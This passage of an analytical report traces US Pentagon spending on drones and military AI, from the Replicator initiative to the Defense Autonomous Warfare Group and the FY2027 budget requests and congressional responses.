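Senior officials were more positive, but did not say how many systems had arrived. In written testimony in June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited the initiative with "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". He was asking Congress to fund more of them. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the work had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. In December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands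 US forces in the Indo-Pacific, called Replicator "very much alive" and described live exercises with its systems.

The Pentagon repeated the process once, starting Replicator 2 in September 2024 to protect bases and troops from small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth moved the effort's resources to a new counter-drone task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

### The criticism

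The earliest complaint about Replicator was its secrecy. An October 2023 hearing of a House Armed Services Committee panel opened with questions about what Replicator was and whether it could work. Some companies called the Pentagon's approach disorganized and confusing. Hicks, who had a personal stake in the initiative's reputation, replied that releasing details would help China and that her department had given Congress nearly 40 briefings in under a year. In their history, she and Sherman concede that disclosing the total cost and funding plan sooner might have prevented some of the criticism.

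Critics also doubted that small drones could cover the distances of the Pacific or cope with its weather. Hicks and Sherman answer that the Indo-Pacific command had asked DIU to accelerate such systems. Replicator also supported an Air Force effort to make long-range strikes cheaper, although Allen described that work as still developmental. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined how well the first selections met the command's needs. It would be the best evidence on this point, but it is secret and has no redacted version. In January 2026, four months after the evaluation's release, the Congressional Research Service still listed it as ongoing and suggested a Government Accountability Office review as an option for Congress.

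The objection about speed has held up best. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told the October 2023 hearing that the Pentagon's acquisition system could not meet Replicator's schedule except in rare cases outside the normal budget rules. Hicks had chosen to stay inside those rules, partly because Senate appropriators had warned against going around them. To save time, she had approvals run in parallel. She reported that some competitive awards came three or four months after Congress provided the money, about a third of the usual time. But the Pentagon still did not have thousands of drones in the field by the summer of 2025. Hicks and Sherman blame much of the difficulty on late budgets, which is close to Greenwalt's point.

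In 2024, Senate appropriators found that the Pentagon had not finished planning the doctrine, training and testing that troops would need to use the new systems.

### Swarms and human control

Replicator revived the debate over drone swarms and fully autonomous weapons. Konaev and colleagues had thought these received too much attention compared with tools that support human judgment. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the initiative a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons", according to Axios.

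In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another to carry out a mission, whereas a large fleet may have a pilot for each drone. Replicator funded steps toward swarming. Its second group of selections emphasized software for communications, command and control, and collaboration between different types of drone. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. Hicks protected this part of the budget, so the software, unlike other additions to the second group, did not have to come with its own funding. Kumar recalled spending "a lot of our resources" on data libraries, software and increasingly complex tests. For the Navy, DIU sought uncrewed boats and software that would let them swarm.

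The technology was far from ready. In November 2023, a reporter told Hicks that a boat maker could make 500 vessels follow one another in formation "tomorrow" but thought the complex behavior the military wanted was far off. Hicks agreed that software was the key problem. Six months later, Pentagon officials told DefenseScoop that they still had to label data, develop models and review whether the systems complied with policy. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still expected swarming to require further advances in AI, communications or both.

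The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in August that US military AI consisted mostly of narrow tools that help people process data, and that drones still needed significant pilot involvement. The 2020 report was therefore right about how much humans would continue to do. It was less useful as a guide to priorities, since swarming software became part of the Pentagon's best-known drone initiative within four years.

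US policy requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous systems before the military uses them. Critics cited in The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's bet on autonomous warfare* call this a temporary safeguard that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate. The policy also doesn't specify how much an operator must decide in each attack, and the Pentagon has released too little about Replicator's systems to show how much their operators do decide.

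## The fiscal 2026 and 2027 budgets

Replicator's late $500 million came from the July 2025 reconciliation law. The law provided about $152 billion for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Budget documents call this one-time money "mandatory" and the money in the annual defense act "discretionary". The law named broad purposes and some specific weapons, but Congress attached no report tying each sum to a budget line, so the law's AI spending is hard to trace.

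The Pentagon had planned on this money. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $113.3 billion requested through reconciliation on top of $848.3 billion in annual funds, partly to counter "China's unprecedented military buildup". But almost a year after the law passed, the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed) only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

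The FY2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Pentagon had previously published totals for autonomy for FY2020 and FY2021. The $13.4 billion is more than three times the larger of those, $3.7 billion, but some of the growth may come from counting more programs.

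Much less spending on autonomy and AI is identifiable in the funding Congress then provided. The president signed the FY2026 defense act in February 2026. The DAWG, Replicator's successor, received $225.9 million for the year, but most other such spending is inside larger programs.

### The DAWG request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the DAWG in FY2027, about 240 times what the group had received the year before. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), $1 billion of the request, less than 2 percent, would come from annual funds and $53.6 billion from a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed.

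The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts.

| Part | $ billions | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on and under the sea, and on land |
| Defense against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection, covering more than 250 sites |
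| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and controls that let many systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Less than a third of the money would go to buying uncrewed systems. Software would get 8 percent, or $4.5 billion, which is about nine times Replicator's annual budget. The software money would pay for mission control and "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives a group of machines a goal and leaves more of the detail to them.

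The Pentagon requested all of this as research and development money, even though much of it is for purchases and logistics. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, explained that research funds can buy equipment, though typically not a large lot of one item. He argued that research funds suit drones because drone designs change within weeks. A search of the research budget would therefore count even the leased warehouses in this request as research, although it would have missed most of Replicator.

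The 240-fold increase also exaggerates the growth of the DAWG itself. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests technology with companies, and said the military services would run many of the programs. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. If so, some of the $53.6 billion could be for work previously budgeted elsewhere.

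The Pentagon's other totals suggest that most of the Drone Dominance money is new. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of the FY2027 budget lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance. The remaining $14.8 billion is slightly more than the $13.4 billion requested for all autonomous systems in FY2026. If the Pentagon had moved large existing programs into Drone Dominance, the remainder should have been smaller than the FY2026 request. This comparison assumes the two years' categories are similar, which the Pentagon has not shown.

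### The AI request

The FY2027 request also included $58.5 billion for AI together with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The Department of War lists four main parts:

- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion for putting existing AI technologies into military platforms, systems and office work
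- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, two command-and-control programs
- $2.2 billion for research and development of new AI techniques

The arsenal is mostly a plan to replace scattered purchases of computer chips. The Pentagon says its separate clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, are inefficient and financially unsustainable. It wants government-owned infrastructure, plus some facilities owned and run by contractors. Regional computing centers in the United States and abroad would train and run AI systems, and units in the field would get smaller computers in containers.

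All $46.0 billion was to come from reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service lists only $29.5 billion for the arsenal, but it counts just procurement and research. The other $16.5 billion is probably for operations, maintenance or construction. The Service found no annual procurement or research money for the arsenal. This is an odd way to fund data centers, which need new chips, electricity and staff long after they open.

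The reconciliation request contains two smaller AI items, $2.4 billion for a largely secret effort called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the military's use of AI. The Pentagon doesn't say whether the $58.5 billion includes them. If it does, $48.9 billion of the total would come from reconciliation and $9.6 billion from the annual budget. If it doesn't, the annual budget would supply $12.5 billion.

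### What can be added together

The DAWG's $54.6 billion and the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems are different totals that share $39.2 billion, so adding them would count that money twice. The DAWG figure also includes $14.4 billion for defense against drones, which the Pentagon counts in a separate counter-drone total of $20.6 billion.

Adding the autonomous-systems and counter-drone totals avoids the problem and gives $74.6 billion. Hurst's briefing listed $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $21 billion for other drone and counter-drone programs, which add up to the same total. The equivalent FY2026 request was $16.5 billion, so the total grew to about 4.5 times that amount, far less than 240 times.

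The AI and drone totals are harder to combine because they may count some of the same spending. Drone Dominance and the AI arsenal are separate rows in the reconciliation request, so they can be added without double counting, for a total of $99.6 billion. But the $6.8 billion for applying AI covers "maneuvering" and "sensing", which could include software for drones already counted under autonomy. The Pentagon gives no figure for any overlap.

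The FY2027 overview provides some of the figures CSET had asked for: the autonomy total and a breakdown of AI spending, though it mixes AI with command and control. It still omits the other figures CSET wanted, which are the overlap between AI and autonomy and the amount for basic AI research.

### The bet on reconciliation

Hurst said the reconciliation request included high-priority programs because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, many of the increases were meant to happen only once, and technologies such as drones were changing quickly.

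Senate appropriators saw the same features as weaknesses, though they objected to the method of funding rather than to drones or AI. They pointed to the slow use of the 2025 money and argued that companies need steady funding before they will invest in research and factories. Stopgap laws also don't extend reconciliation programs when Congress fails to pass a budget on time.

In June 2026, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another defense reconciliation bill. According to Defense Daily, Mitch McConnell, the Republican senator handling the defense spending bill, thought it "safe to conclude" that there would not be one. House appropriators called the reconciliation approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk, which also reports that President Trump urged Republicans to pass the $350 billion bill immediately.

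By November, support had weakened further. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He left open the possibility of a smaller bill to cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

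### What the committees offered instead

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 defense bill on 24 June 2026 by 34 votes to 27. The committee considered only the annual part of the request, so it gave the DAWG the $1 billion requested and the AI arsenal nothing. The committee's summary, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), also lists $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force that had taken over Replicator 2's resources, and $977 million to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly with piloted fighters. In the summary, the committee promises "maximum support" for applied AI but gives no amount.

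House appropriators also added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending and the Future of Trump's Battleship* reports that they wanted FY2028 budget documents to show a program's full funding, whichever kind of law provides it. This would make it easier to follow a program like the DAWG from year to year.

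The separate defense policy bills authorize programs but don't provide the money. Both the House version and the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would authorize the DAWG's $1 billion. The Senate committee's version would also limit the group's funds, along with the defense secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon delivers reports that Congress has already required.

Senate appropriators went further than the House in November. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an "additional" $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. If the DAWG money is on top of the $1 billion requested, the group would get about $4 billion, which is 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but almost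 18 times the group's FY2026 funding. The committee spread the extra drone money across the services.

The items in the same summary leave little money for the AI arsenal. They include $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. With the $5 billion for drones and counter-drone work, they total about $61 billion. If all of them count toward the $69 billion that the committee moved, about $8 billion is left for everything else. The request for computing was $46 billion.

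The committee made these changes without increasing the overall budget. Its recommended total of $1.073 trillion almost exactly matches the annual request for the programs in the bill, so it had to find the money elsewhere, partly by paying for several ships in installments. A program moved into the annual budget gets steadier funding, but it must compete with ships and aircraft for a limited total.

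### Nothing enacted for fiscal 2027

Congress had not passed an FY2027 defense appropriations act by the end of November 2026. It had instead passed a continuing resolution on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that the resolution would fund the government through 11 December. The Senate text of the appropriations act was a committee draft dated 15 November.

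Another stopgap seemed likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, as expecting one that would last until February or March. Unless Congress makes an exception, the stopgap would hold the DAWG's funding near the FY2026 level, which could leave it well below even its $1 billion annual request for months.

### The wars and rivals behind the money

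Pentagon officials mainly pointed to Ukraine when explaining the drone request. Whitney described Ukrainian forces using drones against other drones cheaply and in large numbers, and said the US military needed to learn to do the same. The reconciliation request cites lessons from "recent conflicts" without naming the conflicts. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations panel, used the same phrase in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) to explain the need for more munitions, weapons and technology.

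China appears more often as a reason for the budget as a whole. The Pentagon's overview lists deterring China as one of four priorities, and Senate appropriators list China first among the adversaries they cite as reasons for their bill, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The 2026 war with Iran has strengthened the case for new weapons but also increased competition for the money to buy them. The White House requested extra money for the war in June, and Pentagon officials had warned that such a request could overlap with weapons in the FY2027 budget. Senate appropriators concluded that the year's military operations had exposed thin munitions stocks and slow purchases of new technology, but their bill puts far more of the converted money into munitions than into drones.

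### Computing compared with drones

Konaev and colleagues had worried that AI unrelated to autonomy was getting too little attention. By their component estimate, it received about $1.9 billion from FY2018 to FY2020, or 11 percent of the combined research money for AI and autonomy.

By contrast, the FY2027 request includes slightly more for AI and joint command and control ($58.5 billion) than for autonomous systems ($54.0 billion). This balance depends less on reconciliation than the headline totals suggest. Without the identified reconciliation money, AI and command systems would still have $9.6 billion to $12.5 billion, compared with $14.8 billion for autonomous systems. These figures overstate spending on AI unrelated to autonomy, because some of the money would pay for software in drones. They also cover far more than the early research that CSET counted.

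Some of the proposed projects closely match what CSET thought the military was neglecting. The $500 million for faster adoption would support cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance, all of which can use AI without a vehicle. Funding for research has grown much less than funding for computing. The $2.2 billion requested for new AI techniques is only a little above CSET's component estimate of just under $2 billion a year. That estimate covered fewer parts of the Pentagon and came before several years of high inflation.

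Enacted funding does not show the same shift. The clearest FY2026 amounts are $225.9 million for the DAWG and $68.2 million for Army AI research, a ratio of more than three to one in favor of drones. That is weak evidence about total spending, since a new drone office is easier to find in a budget than AI software spread through hundreds of programs. Both committees' FY2027 bills specify money for the DAWG. The House committee's bill provides none for the AI arsenal, and the Senate committee's bill appears to have room for only a small part of it. The large increase for AI unrelated to autonomy has so far only been requested, and most of it depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress is unlikely to pass.
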